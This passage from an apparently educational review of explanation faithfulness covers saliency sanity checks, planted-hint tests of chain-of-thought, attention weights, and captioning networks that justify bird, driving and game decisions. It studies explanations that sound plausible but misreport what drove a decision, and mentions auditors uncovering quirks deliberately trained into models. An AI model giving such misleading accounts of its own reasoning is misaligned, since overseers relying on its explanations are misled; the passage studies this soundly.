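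Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the test depends on the choice of inputs. They chose pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids absurd cases such as medically inconsistent patients. But in realistic lift scenes with the jackets and the patient, one seldom appears without the other. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead limit one of their sets to questions that the reader would answer differently from the tested model, so the reader has to rely on the explanation.

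A reader can also fail to predict a model's answer because it lacks some unrelated piece of knowledge. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on what the model believes about dollar bills, so even an entirely faithful explanation could fail to help. Individual explanations can also be bad even when explanations help on average. In the study, between 5% and 15% of them led every reader to the wrong prediction.

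A high score may not show faithfulness at all. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from about 36% to 32% in the largest case. They take this difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but another model with no access to the first one's internal state could supply most of the gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this kind of test to measure usefulness, but notes that it can also count as a special case of faithfulness.

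### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for a decision. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals.

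The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM does something similar for larger regions of the image. Two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

Other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, people could still make out the photographed bird in the integrated-gradients map, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the decision were unrelated to those in the original map. Such methods roughly multiply the gradient by each pixel's brightness, so the picture shows through even when the gradient is random.

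Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95% of the training set but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compared maps like these with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two looked very similar, so a map can look like a good explanation without depending on the network it is supposed to explain.

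Scrambling the robot's weights would quickly expose a captioning network that looks only at the photograph. The robot would choose more or less at random, but the captions would still mention the patient whenever a trolley was in view. If the captioning network reads the robot's activations, the captions will probably change, perhaps into nonsense. This change would show that the captions depend on the robot's network, but not that they identified the right cue before the scrambling.

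Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that the scores can mislead in both directions. The usual measure of similarity depends on how far two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so a method can easily get an excellent score by producing noise.

A faithful method can also score badly, because scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues found that, in one network with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated. In that case, an explanation that changed completely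 would be less faithful than one that changed a little.

### Planting a cue

In all these tests, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers can get round this by planting a cue. The hospital could train a robot on photographs that have a small blue square in the corner whenever yielding earns the higher reward. It would check that the square alone makes the robot yield, then see whether the explanations mention the square.

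With language models, researchers can put the cue in the question without retraining the model. Hase and Potts add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention its influence, and if it doesn't, the explanation shouldn't claim that it did. Hase and Potts combine the two requirements in one score, the square root of the product of two shares. The first is the share of influential hints whose influence the explanations mention, and the second is the share of the other hints that the explanations don't claim had an influence.

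This score is √(4/150 × 50/50), or about 16%, for the 200 images, with all four mentions of the jackets falling on images where removing them made a difference. A captioning network that gave the jackets as the reason every time would score zero, because it would be wrong about all 50 images where removing them made no difference.

Success on this test with planted cues may not carry over to natural ones. Hase and Potts trained models to give explanations that help a reader predict their answers. The training raised the score by 35 points with planted hints, but it raised the reader's accuracy by only 2 points on more general questions. These figures use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. The improvement also didn't carry over from hints that recommend an answer to hints that argue against one.

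Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for interpreting a language model's activations did not help predict which edits to a question would change the model's ordinary behaviour. The same tools had helped auditors uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. A planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as something foreign to the question, while the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the question. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

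A planted cue must also influence the model's answers for the test to be useful. In one of Hase and Potts's experiments, one set of hints changed a model's answers 35% of the time and another only 16%. Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models increasingly resist such hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for its explanation to report, so the test becomes less informative as models become more capable.

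### When the tests disagree

An explanation method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Binder and colleagues compared weight-scrambling with a test that blurs the supposedly important parts of an image. Guided Backpropagation did much worse than the gradient-based methods on the scrambling test but much better on the blurring test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of scrambling also depend on the task. On tasks designed to remove this problem, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed.

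Recent studies of explanations in words report similar conflicts. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two measures to score how faithfully language models explained their own answers. The measures could disagree substantially, so a developer who kept only the explanations scored as most faithful would keep different ones depending on the measure. The choice of measure also affected how much the explanations helped a model that received them as worked examples.

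Shanklin and colleagues argue that many such conflicts don't come from faulty measurement. They analysed eight measures that change the input and observe the model's response, and proved that three of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two robots show how this can happen. The table gives their chances of yielding:

| Robot | Patient and jackets | Jackets removed | Patient removed |
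|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to either cue | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Yields only to both together | 98% | 2% | 2% |

The explanation "because of the jackets" can mean that the decision needed the jackets or that the jackets were enough for it. Removing the jackets tests the first claim and keeping only the jackets tests the second, so the tests can give different results without either being wrong. For the robot that yields to either cue, the explanation fails the first test, since the robot still yields without the jackets, but passes the second, since the jackets alone are enough. For the robot that needs both cues, the results are reversed.

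On this view, the purpose of an explanation determines which test it should pass. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to American lenders, who must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 to a risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons will list the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting the borrowing figure alone would take 4 off the score, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

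This argument is convincing for tests that change the input, but it doesn't justify every conflict. Random noise is not a useful explanation for any reasonable purpose, so its high score on the weight-scrambling test is a defect in how researchers score that test. Scrambling is best used to reject explanations that ignore the network altogether.

An unescorted patient who had to wait at the lift wants to know what would have made the robot give way. An engineer may want to know whether a red jacket can stop the robot when nobody is ill. A captioning network could help both of them more by producing claims such as "I would have boarded if the jackets had been blue", which the hospital can check by editing one photograph.

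## A captioning network that justifies decisions from outside

Image captioning means producing a sentence that describes a picture. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to do this with two neural networks joined together. The first converts the picture into a list of numbers that represent its visual features. The second uses this list to build a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the picture and the words so far. After "a bird with a red", for example, "beak" might get 40% and "bench" almost nothing. The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and continues until it draws an end marker. Training on pictures captioned by people raises the probability that the network gives to each word in those captions.

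MindBlog's *Teaching A.I. to explain itself* (2017) quotes the journalist Cliff Kuang on how Trevor Darrell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested soon afterwards that decisions could be explained in the same way. When someone at a talk complained that the techniques Darrell was describing would never be explainable, he answered that you could again join two networks, one to do the task and one to describe it. Boston University's *AI Research Seeks to Grow Trust between Humans and Computers* presents his later work with Kate Saenko and Zeynep Akata as an "interpreter" for AI, the same word Gazzaniga used for the part of the brain that came up with a reason for choosing the shovel.

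### Rewarding sentences that give away the species

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built what they believed was the first deep network to justify visual decisions in words. An existing classifier decided which of 200 North American bird species a photograph showed, and it was right 84% of the time. The dataset had 11,788 photographs, each with five human-written sentences describing the bird.

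The researchers wanted an explanation to name features that are visible in the photograph and set the species apart, such as a western grebe's red eye. A description can be accurate but too general, since a large bird with a white neck and a black back could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. A definition lists what is typical of a species, whether or not the photograph shows it.

Their captioning network takes in 8,192 numbers from the layer just before the classifier's output, along with a code for the species the classifier predicted. To make the codes, the researchers trained another sentence-producing network and averaged its internal state over the sentences for each species. The code for a species therefore already reflects how people usually describe it.

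Training combines two aims. The first is to match the sentences people wrote, which the researchers measure with a *relevance loss*:

L_R = −(1/N) ΣΣ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

The w's are the words of a person's sentence, I is the image, C is the species and N is the number of sentences in the batch. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but the sign is needed for training to minimize the loss.) A word adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 2.3 if the network gave it one tenth. A low loss therefore means that the network predicts people's wording well.

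Matching people's wording isn't enough, because many of the people wrote sentences that fit several species. The second aim is to produce sentences from which a reader could guess the species. The reader is a third network, which receives only the sentence and gives each species a probability. The reward for a sentence w̃ is the probability it gives to the right species:

R(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

Training then minimises L_R − λE[R(w̃)], where λ sets how much guessability counts relative to matching people's sentences. Because the program draws the words at random, the researchers use the policy gradient, the method that trained the lift robot.

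Take a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, which is black with red eyes, and suppose that the captioning network can produce only two sentences, each with probability one half. "This is a black bird" fits many species, so the reader might give the cowbird a probability of 0.03. "This is a black bird with a red eye" might raise that to 0.45. If a single weight controls the choice, as in the simplest lift robot, the average update with λ at 1 is

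½ × 0.45 × ½ − ½ × 0.03 × ½ = 0.105.

With a step size of one, the probability of mentioning the eye rises from 50% to about 52.6%. After many such updates, the network mentions the eye nearly every time.

### Testing the explanations on bird watchers

Hendricks and colleagues trained five versions of the captioning network to find out what each ingredient contributed. They scored how closely each version's sentences matched sentences written by people, using a standard measure called CIDEr that counts shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight. They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the five sentences for each of 91 photographs, with 1 for the sentence that best explained the classification.

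| Captioning network | CIDEr (higher is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and species, with reward | 56.7 | 2.78 |
| Species only | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and species, no reward | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph only, no reward | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Photograph only, with reward | 51.9 | 3.22 |

The full version came first on both measures. The reader network also identified the right species from 59.13% of the full version's sentences, compared with 22.32% of those from the plain description network, which used only the photograph and was trained without the reward. Hendricks and colleagues call this comparison unfair, because the reward had trained some of the networks to do well with the same reader.

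The same reader could name the species from only 22% of the unseen human-written sentences. The full network's sentences may be easier to identify because they mention more distinctive features. But the network could also have learned which phrases this reader associates with each species. Because the network receives a code for the species, it could choose those phrases without using much detail from the image.

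The bird watchers' rankings are more informative because they had not trained any of the networks, but they favoured the full version only slightly. Random ranking would have given every version a mean rank of 3, and the full version was only 0.14 of a place ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up never received the photographs, so it produced the same sentence for every picture of a species. (The paper's text puts the plain description network second, but its table shows it fourth.) With two judges and such a small gap, the result is weak evidence that experts preferred explanations based on the specific photograph.

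The photograph does make a difference in individual cases. The species-only version describes every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one photographed without it, while the full version mentions the spot only for the bird that has it.

### What the training leaves out

A more serious problem is that no term in the loss depends on which cues the classifier used. The relevance loss compares the network's words with a person's description of the photograph. The reward depends on whether a reader can guess the species from the sentence, and it uses the true species from the dataset, regardless of the classifier's answer.

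Suppose one classifier recognises bronzed cowbirds by their red eyes, another recognises them by the fence posts they sit on, and both get the same photographs right. People's sentences about the photographs and the reader's guesses are the same in either case. "This is a black bird with a red eye" therefore gets the same loss and the same reward with either classifier, though it is false as an explanation of how the second one decides.

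The captioning network has some connection to the decision, because it takes in the classifier's activations, but its captions can still mention features the classifier didn't use. The activations can hold traces of those features, and nothing in training discourages captions that mention them. Even without such a trace, a caption could mention a red eye, because the species code carries the information that people describe cowbirds that way.

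Hendricks and colleagues stress that the people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining why a bird belonged to a species. The only word that claims a cause, "because", comes from a template rather than from the captioning network. The system outputs a statement such as "This is a Kentucky warbler", adds "because", and then adds the sentence that the network produced.

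The researchers deliberately chose to produce justifications rather than introspective explanations, because they thought people who know nothing about neural networks would get little from "because filter 2 has a high activation". The problem arises when someone treats a justification as a report of what produced the decision. Some of the sentences may well be true reports, since red eyes help distinguish cowbirds and an accurate classifier has to respond to something that distinguishes species. In their 2016 evaluation, the researchers compared the sentences with photographs, species and expert opinion, but they did not test whether editing out the red eye changed the classifier's answer.

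Hendricks and colleagues did change one of the captioning network's inputs, by giving it photographs with the code for the wrong species. With the right code, the network described a cliff swallow as having a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. With the code for the painted bunting, a colourful species, the same photograph produced "a red belly and a blue head", neither of which the swallow had. A photograph of a Baltimore oriole with the bunting's code produced the same sentence as a photograph of a painted bunting.

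The researchers point out that the photographs still had some influence, as the red and yellow in the oriole's sentence are close to its actual yellow-orange. But a captioning network receives the wrong species code whenever the classifier makes a mistake, as this one did for 16% of photographs. The network may then justify the mistake with features typical of the wrong species but absent from the picture. Real mistakes usually involve similar species, so the invented features would probably be harder to notice than a blue head.

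The hospital would face the same problem if its robot yielded by mistake to a healthy visitor in a red jacket. A captioning network given the decision to yield as input might mention a patient who wasn't there.

### Naming things that are not in the picture

Ordinary captioning networks also name things that are absent. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often this happened in everyday photographs. Their measure, CHAIR, covers 80 kinds of object. It counts an object as absent if people neither labelled it in the picture nor mentioned it in their own captions for that picture. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and the other gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption describes a woman talking on a phone on a bench, but there is no bench, one of the three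 objects is absent, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first version and 1 on the second.

Depending on the network, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object. The highest rate was for LRCN, the design on which Hendricks and colleagues had based their bird captioner. Most networks did worse when the test pictures combined objects in ways that the training captions had not. For a network called TopDown, the rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. This is a problem for the hospital, which most needs reliable explanations in unfamiliar situations, such as when an urgent patient arrives at the lift without an escort.

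Reward training often made the problem worse. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five networks before and after training with the CIDEr score as the reward. Three of them named absent objects more often afterwards, one did so less often and one didn't change. TopDown's CIDEr score improved from 107.6 to 117.2, but its share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. CIDEr evidently doesn't penalise invented objects enough. The caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87, while one that described only a woman talking on a phone scored 0.54.

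The researchers also looked into where the invented objects came from. They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions matched the captioning networks' mistakes. One network described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The picture model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model predicted "fork" as the next word. In general, the networks that invented more objects made mistakes that resembled the word model's. They were completing familiar phrases rather than simply misidentifying something in the picture.

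The bird captioner can also get such habits from its species code, and the wrong-code demonstration suggests that this code can have a strong effect. A captioning network for the lift robot might similarly learn that "patient" usually follows "I yielded because a".

These networks are now old, but the CHAIR measure is still in use. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), a study of invented content, applies it to models that produce long, detailed descriptions.

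### Checking each phrase against the picture

In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), some of the original team tried to stop the bird captioner from inventing features by adding a *phrase-critic*, a network that scores how well a sentence fits a photograph. The old captioner produces 100 candidate sentences. The system discards those that the captioner rates as very improbable, which removes ungrammatical ones such as a sentence that mentions a long neck twice. It then splits each remaining sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". Another network, trained on a large collection of labelled everyday pictures, finds the region of the photograph that best fits each phrase and scores the match. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and match scores into a single score for the sentence, and the system outputs the highest-scoring sentence.

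To train the critic, the researchers needed sentences that were wrong in specific ways. They took accurate sentences and changed a colour, a size or a body part, so that a "yellow belly" might become a "yellow beak". They made ten such sentences for each photograph and trained the critic with a *ranking loss*:

L = max(0, S_wrong − S_right + 1)

S_right and S_wrong are the critic's scores for the accurate and the altered sentence. If they are 2 and 0.5, the loss is zero and the critic doesn't change. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the accurate sentence scores higher, but by less than the required margin of 1, so the loss is 0.7 and training pushes the scores further apart.

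The team asked people to check the sentences against 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 61.97% of the sentences that the critic chose, compared with 52.10% for the old captioner. (The paper's text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) Choosing sentences by the average of the region scores, without the critic, did slightly worse than the old captioner, at 49.85%. So the critic helped, but almost four in ten of the sentences it chose still contained a mistake. One photograph showed a bird with a black beak holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence described the beak as red.

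The critic did better on a separate test with everyday pictures, where a caption might contain one wrong word. It classified captions as right or wrong with 87% accuracy, compared with about 64% for the best earlier system.

A perfect critic would ensure that every explanation is grounded, but not that any is faithful. The critic receives only the sentence and the photograph, and nothing from the decision network, so it should approve a sentence that cites the trolley as readily as one that cites the red jackets. If a hospital scrambled all the robot's weights, the critic would still give each sentence the same score.

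Grounding can even work against faithfulness. Suppose a classifier had mistaken the fruit for the beak and so named the wrong species. A faithful explanation would cite a red beak, because the apparent red beak misled the classifier. A better critic would reject this sentence and choose one about features the bird really had, which would hide the cause of the mistake.

Hendricks and colleagues also used the critic to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. The system finds a similar-looking bird of that species, lists the features in that bird's explanation, and picks the one that fits the original photograph least well. For a crested auklet, it generates the explanation that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it doesn't have a long flat bill. The researchers suggest the alternative wording that a cormorant would have had such a bill. Unlike the lift robot's claim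 about blue jackets, this claim is about cormorants rather than the decision network, so it could be true even if the classifier did not use bills.

### Learning from people's own reasons

One shortcoming of the bird captioner is easier to fix, since researchers can collect sentences in which people do give reasons. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, did this for the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They asked 12 people to think aloud while playing and collected 225 moves, each with a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any move in any position. They then trained a network to translate each move and the positions before and after it into such a sentence.

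On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences were the kind that the grammar called for. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right for 17% to 20% of moves. These figures show that the network learned when people would give a certain reason, but they don't measure whether the reason had anything to do with how a game-playing agent chose the move.

Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalization as what a person would probably say after making the same move, and state that it need not reflect the agent's actual decision process. They argue that people, too, often lack access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet others accept these reasons and learn something from them. The experiments on choice blindness support the first part of this argument. The second part is more doubtful for machines, because long experience helps people judge a porter's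 made-up reason, and they lack such experience with a new robot.

The researchers also showed 53 people videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed utility values, which are numbers that rate the available moves. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, which one participant said "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. Yet for an agent trained by reward, such numbers are closer to the real basis of its choices than the reasons or announcements are.

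Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) then ran a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, collecting more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after every move so the player could explain it. The researchers trained one explaining network on a 7 by 7 window around the frog and another on the whole board. They had found that a reward-trained agent could learn to play well with only a limited window.

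When people compared the two networks' sentences, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave reasons based on the whole board, and 15 preferred the other kind. The whole-board reasons were more detailed and seemed to involve more planning. For example, one justified a move to the right as leaving more time to react to cars from either side. But if the agent takes in only the window, a car outside it cannot have influenced the move, even if mentioning that car would be sensible. People therefore preferred the design that can produce reasons the agent could not have had. The moves explained in this study came from human players, so the ratings show how people respond to such sentences but not whether the sentences are true of an agent.

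In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected written reasons for decisions about everyday pictures. Some decisions answered questions, such as whether a meal was healthy. Others identified what a person was doing, and for these, annotators received the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because". The resulting system answers the question, gives a written reason and highlights the part of the picture the reason is based on.

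Training on reasons improved the sentences. For pictures of activities, judges rated 38.2% of the sentences at least as good as a person's explanation, compared with 22.9% when the researchers trained the same design on descriptions and 17.4% for the 2016 bird design. But the annotators had explained why the correct answer was correct, knowing nothing about the network or how it reached its answers, so their sentences could not teach the system to report its own cues.

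Park and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. People received a picture, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the system's own answer, and had to guess whether the system had been right. Half of the system's answers were correct. Without explanations, people guessed correctly 57.5% of the time for questions and 51.5% for activities. With a sentence and a highlighted region, these figures rose to 70% and 80.5%.

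These gains are large, but they don't require faithful explanations. The system chooses an answer first and then uses it as an input when writing the explanation, so the explanation can reveal the answer. If the correct activity is mowing the lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, anyone can tell that the system was wrong, regardless of why it chose vacuuming.

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the system that highlights two regions of an image, one used in choosing an answer and one used in producing the sentence that justifies it. When the system identified a person as skiing, the first region covered the skis and legs, while the second covered other evidence that the sentence mentioned. The researchers conclude that a system need not rely on the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision. Comparing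 the two regions at least lets an engineer notice the mismatch, which the bird captioner's sentences alone did not.

### From birds to moral decisions

All these tests concerned birds, everyday pictures and a game. Using a captioning network to justify moral decisions, as in the lift example, extends the method, and some of what worked for birds would work less well there.

The guessability reward, for example, encourages the captioning network to mention details when there are 200 species, because a reader needs a fairly specific sentence to pick out one. But the lift robot has only two actions, and almost any sentence that mentions a patient lets a reader guess that the robot yielded. The network could therefore earn nearly the full reward with the same vague sentence every time.

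The training sentences would also be harder to check. Bird watchers largely agree on which features identify a cowbird, and a field guide can settle most disputes, but nurses may disagree about whether a frightened visitor has a claim to the lift. The captioning network would learn whichever reasons its annotators found acceptable and attribute them to the robot. A robot that responds only to red jackets would then appear to share the moral views of the nurses who wrote the sentences.

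The robot's mistakes would be the hardest decisions to explain correctly. In the training scenes, boarding is usually right because nobody at the lift is in urgent need, so annotators would often give that as the reason. If the robot later boarded in front of an urgent patient, the captioning network might well produce "I boarded because nobody here needs urgent care", just as it gave the swallow the bunting's colours. The phrase-critic might not catch this, because it works by finding the thing a phrase names, and this sentence names nothing it could look for in the photograph.

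## A captioning network tied to the decision network's internals

The bird captioner's training did not depend on the cues that the classifier used. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this for a driving network. Their explaining network produces sentences such as "the car stops because the light is red", and it is trained to base them on the parts of the scene that the driving network used.

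### How the driving network weights a scene

The driving network, or controller, takes in the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed. It outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Kim and colleagues trained it to reproduce what human drivers had done in recorded videos, so it learned from right answers, whereas the lift robot learned from reward.

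The controller's first layers divide the scene into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describe each region with 64 numbers. An *attention mechanism* then gives each of the 240 regions a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The controller multiplies each region's numbers by its weight and adds up the results:

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

Here xᵢ is the description of region i and αᵢ is its weight. The later layers, which choose how to drive, receive this sum instead of the full grid. If nearly all the weight is on a traffic light when the car stops, a natural conclusion is that the car stopped for the light.

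Attention weights are less informative when they are spread thinly over the whole scene, so Kim and colleagues added a penalty on their entropy, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is 0 if one region has all the weight and about 5.5 if all 240 regions share it equally. The penalty made the attention maps easier to read but the driving less accurate. Without it, the controller's acceleration was off by an average of 2.29 metres per second squared. The error was 2.68, or 17% larger, at the setting that later produced the best explanations, and 5.02 at the strongest setting. A hospital might likewise have to accept more mistakes from a lift robot that is easier to interpret.

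### Making the explainer use the same regions

After training the controller, the researchers froze its weights and trained three kinds of explaining network. All three receive the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course. The *unaligned* explainer learns its own attention weights freely, so it produces justifications. With *strong alignment*, the explainer has no attention weights of its own for the image and uses the weighted sums the controller computed. With *weak alignment*, the explainer learns its own weights but is penalised when they differ from the controller's.

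The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Wu and Lin used to compare a robot's behaviour with people's. If cᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and eᵢ is the explainer's, the divergence is

D = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/eᵢ).

Suppose a scene has only two regions, a traffic light and a parked van. The controller's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the explainer's are 0.5 and 0.5. Then

D = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

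D would be 1.76 if the explainer's weights were instead 0.1 and 0.9, and zero if they matched the controller's. The measure is not symmetric. If the controller divides its weight equally and the explainer uses 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.51 rather than 0.37. D is therefore larger when the explainer neglects a region that the controller used than when it spreads its weight too widely.

This gives the explainer information that the bird captioner didn't get in training. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead. The aligned explainers produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned one didn't mention that vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right".

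But two networks can attend to the same region of an image while relying on different things in it. At the lift, porters in red jackets stand around the patient's trolley, so the jackets and the patient may fall in the same region. If the robot and the captioning network both give that region all their weight, the penalty is zero, even though the robot may be responding to the jackets while the caption mentions the patient.

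### Reasons from people who were not driving

The explainer learned its wording from sentences that Kim and colleagues collected for 6,984 videos, about 77 hours of driving. Online workers imagined that they were driving instructors, watched each video, and typed what the driver was doing and why. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, and even honest answers would have explained human decisions rather than the controller's. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can currently obtain a true record of the controller's reasons.

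The observers' sentences are still reasonable evidence of what drivers respond to. When two workers annotated the same video, their reasons shared far more phrasing than randomly paired reasons did (97 against 28 on the CIDEr scale). Training a controller to copy human drivers somewhat favours responding to the same things, but the controller could also learn a proxy. If the car ahead usually brakes at red lights, the controller might rely on its brake lights, while every observer writes about the traffic light.

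The researchers compared the explainers' sentences with the observers' and asked three judges to rate the reasons given for 250 clips. They counted a reason as correct if at least two judges rated it correct.

| Explainer | Entropy penalty on controller | CIDEr | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | No | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | No | 62.2 | Not rated |
| Strong alignment | Yes | 66.1 | 62.4% |
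| Weak alignment | No | 64.2 | Not rated |
| Weak alignment | Yes | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The ratings don't show that any of the three is better than the others. Weak alignment came first, but it led no alignment by only 5 clips out of 250, and each percentage is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The CIDEr scores are stronger evidence for alignment. However, the biggest gains appear only when the controller also has concentrated attention, and the results table has no unaligned explainer for such a controller. With the entropy penalty off throughout, weak alignment gains about 2 points and strong alignment almost nothing.

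The judges gave their lowest ratings to the strongly aligned explainer, the version tied most tightly to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the controller gives weight to places where something important could be, such as a spot where there might be a stop sign. An explainer restricted to the same evidence may have nothing to describe there.

More importantly, both measures assess how plausible an explanation is. The judges knew what was on the road but not what had caused the controller to act, so they would have accepted a false reason that fit the scene. The researchers describe the benefit of alignment as making explanations more plausible to people.

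They also concede that a region can have a high attention weight without affecting the output. An earlier system by Kim and John Canny tested this by removing highlighted patches and checking whether the steering changed. Discarding the patches that made no difference removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. The 2018 system's designers left this filter for future work, so some of the system's explanations may be aligned with regions that did not influence the car.

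### Whether attention weights explain anything

The same doubt arose about networks that classify text. Many of these combine words using attention weights, much as the driving controller combines regions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the heavily weighted words were responsible for the network's classification.

They first compared the attention weights with a more direct measure of each word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, which means they ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

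Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. One network had judged a review to be negative, with a lot of weight on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on the word "was", that produced the same verdict with the same confidence. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the verdict, so a map that highlights either word is misleading.

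This is probably because these networks read the whole sentence before assigning weights, so the numbers stored for "was" also contain information about "waste" and every other word. When the researchers used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. The driving controller probably has a milder form of the problem, since the numbers for one region also depend on nearby pixels, and its memory keeps some information from earlier frames.

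Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that changing the attention weights by hand creates a network that nobody trained. The part that computes the weights and the part that uses them learned together, so separating them removes the connection that made attention informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

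Their tests produced mixed results. When they retrained the networks with every word weighted equally, accuracy hardly fell on two collections of news texts. Attention can't explain much about a network that does about as well without it. On other tasks it clearly mattered. They took the attention weights from a network that had learned to spot diabetes in hospital notes and gave them to a simple network that reads one word at a time. Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.40 with equal weights to 0.75, so the weights did pick out informative words.

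Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original's verdicts with attention weights as different as possible. This succeeded, but the substitute weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's and were much worse guides for the simple network on three of four tasks. They conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one true account. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention predicts importance only noisily.

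If attention weights are informative only on average, they can be wrong about a particular patient at the lift. Weak alignment copies those weights into the explanation, along with any errors in them.

### Moving the tunnel

None of these networks had learned from reward. Researchers often use saliency maps to explain how reward-trained agents play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims about agents based on such maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

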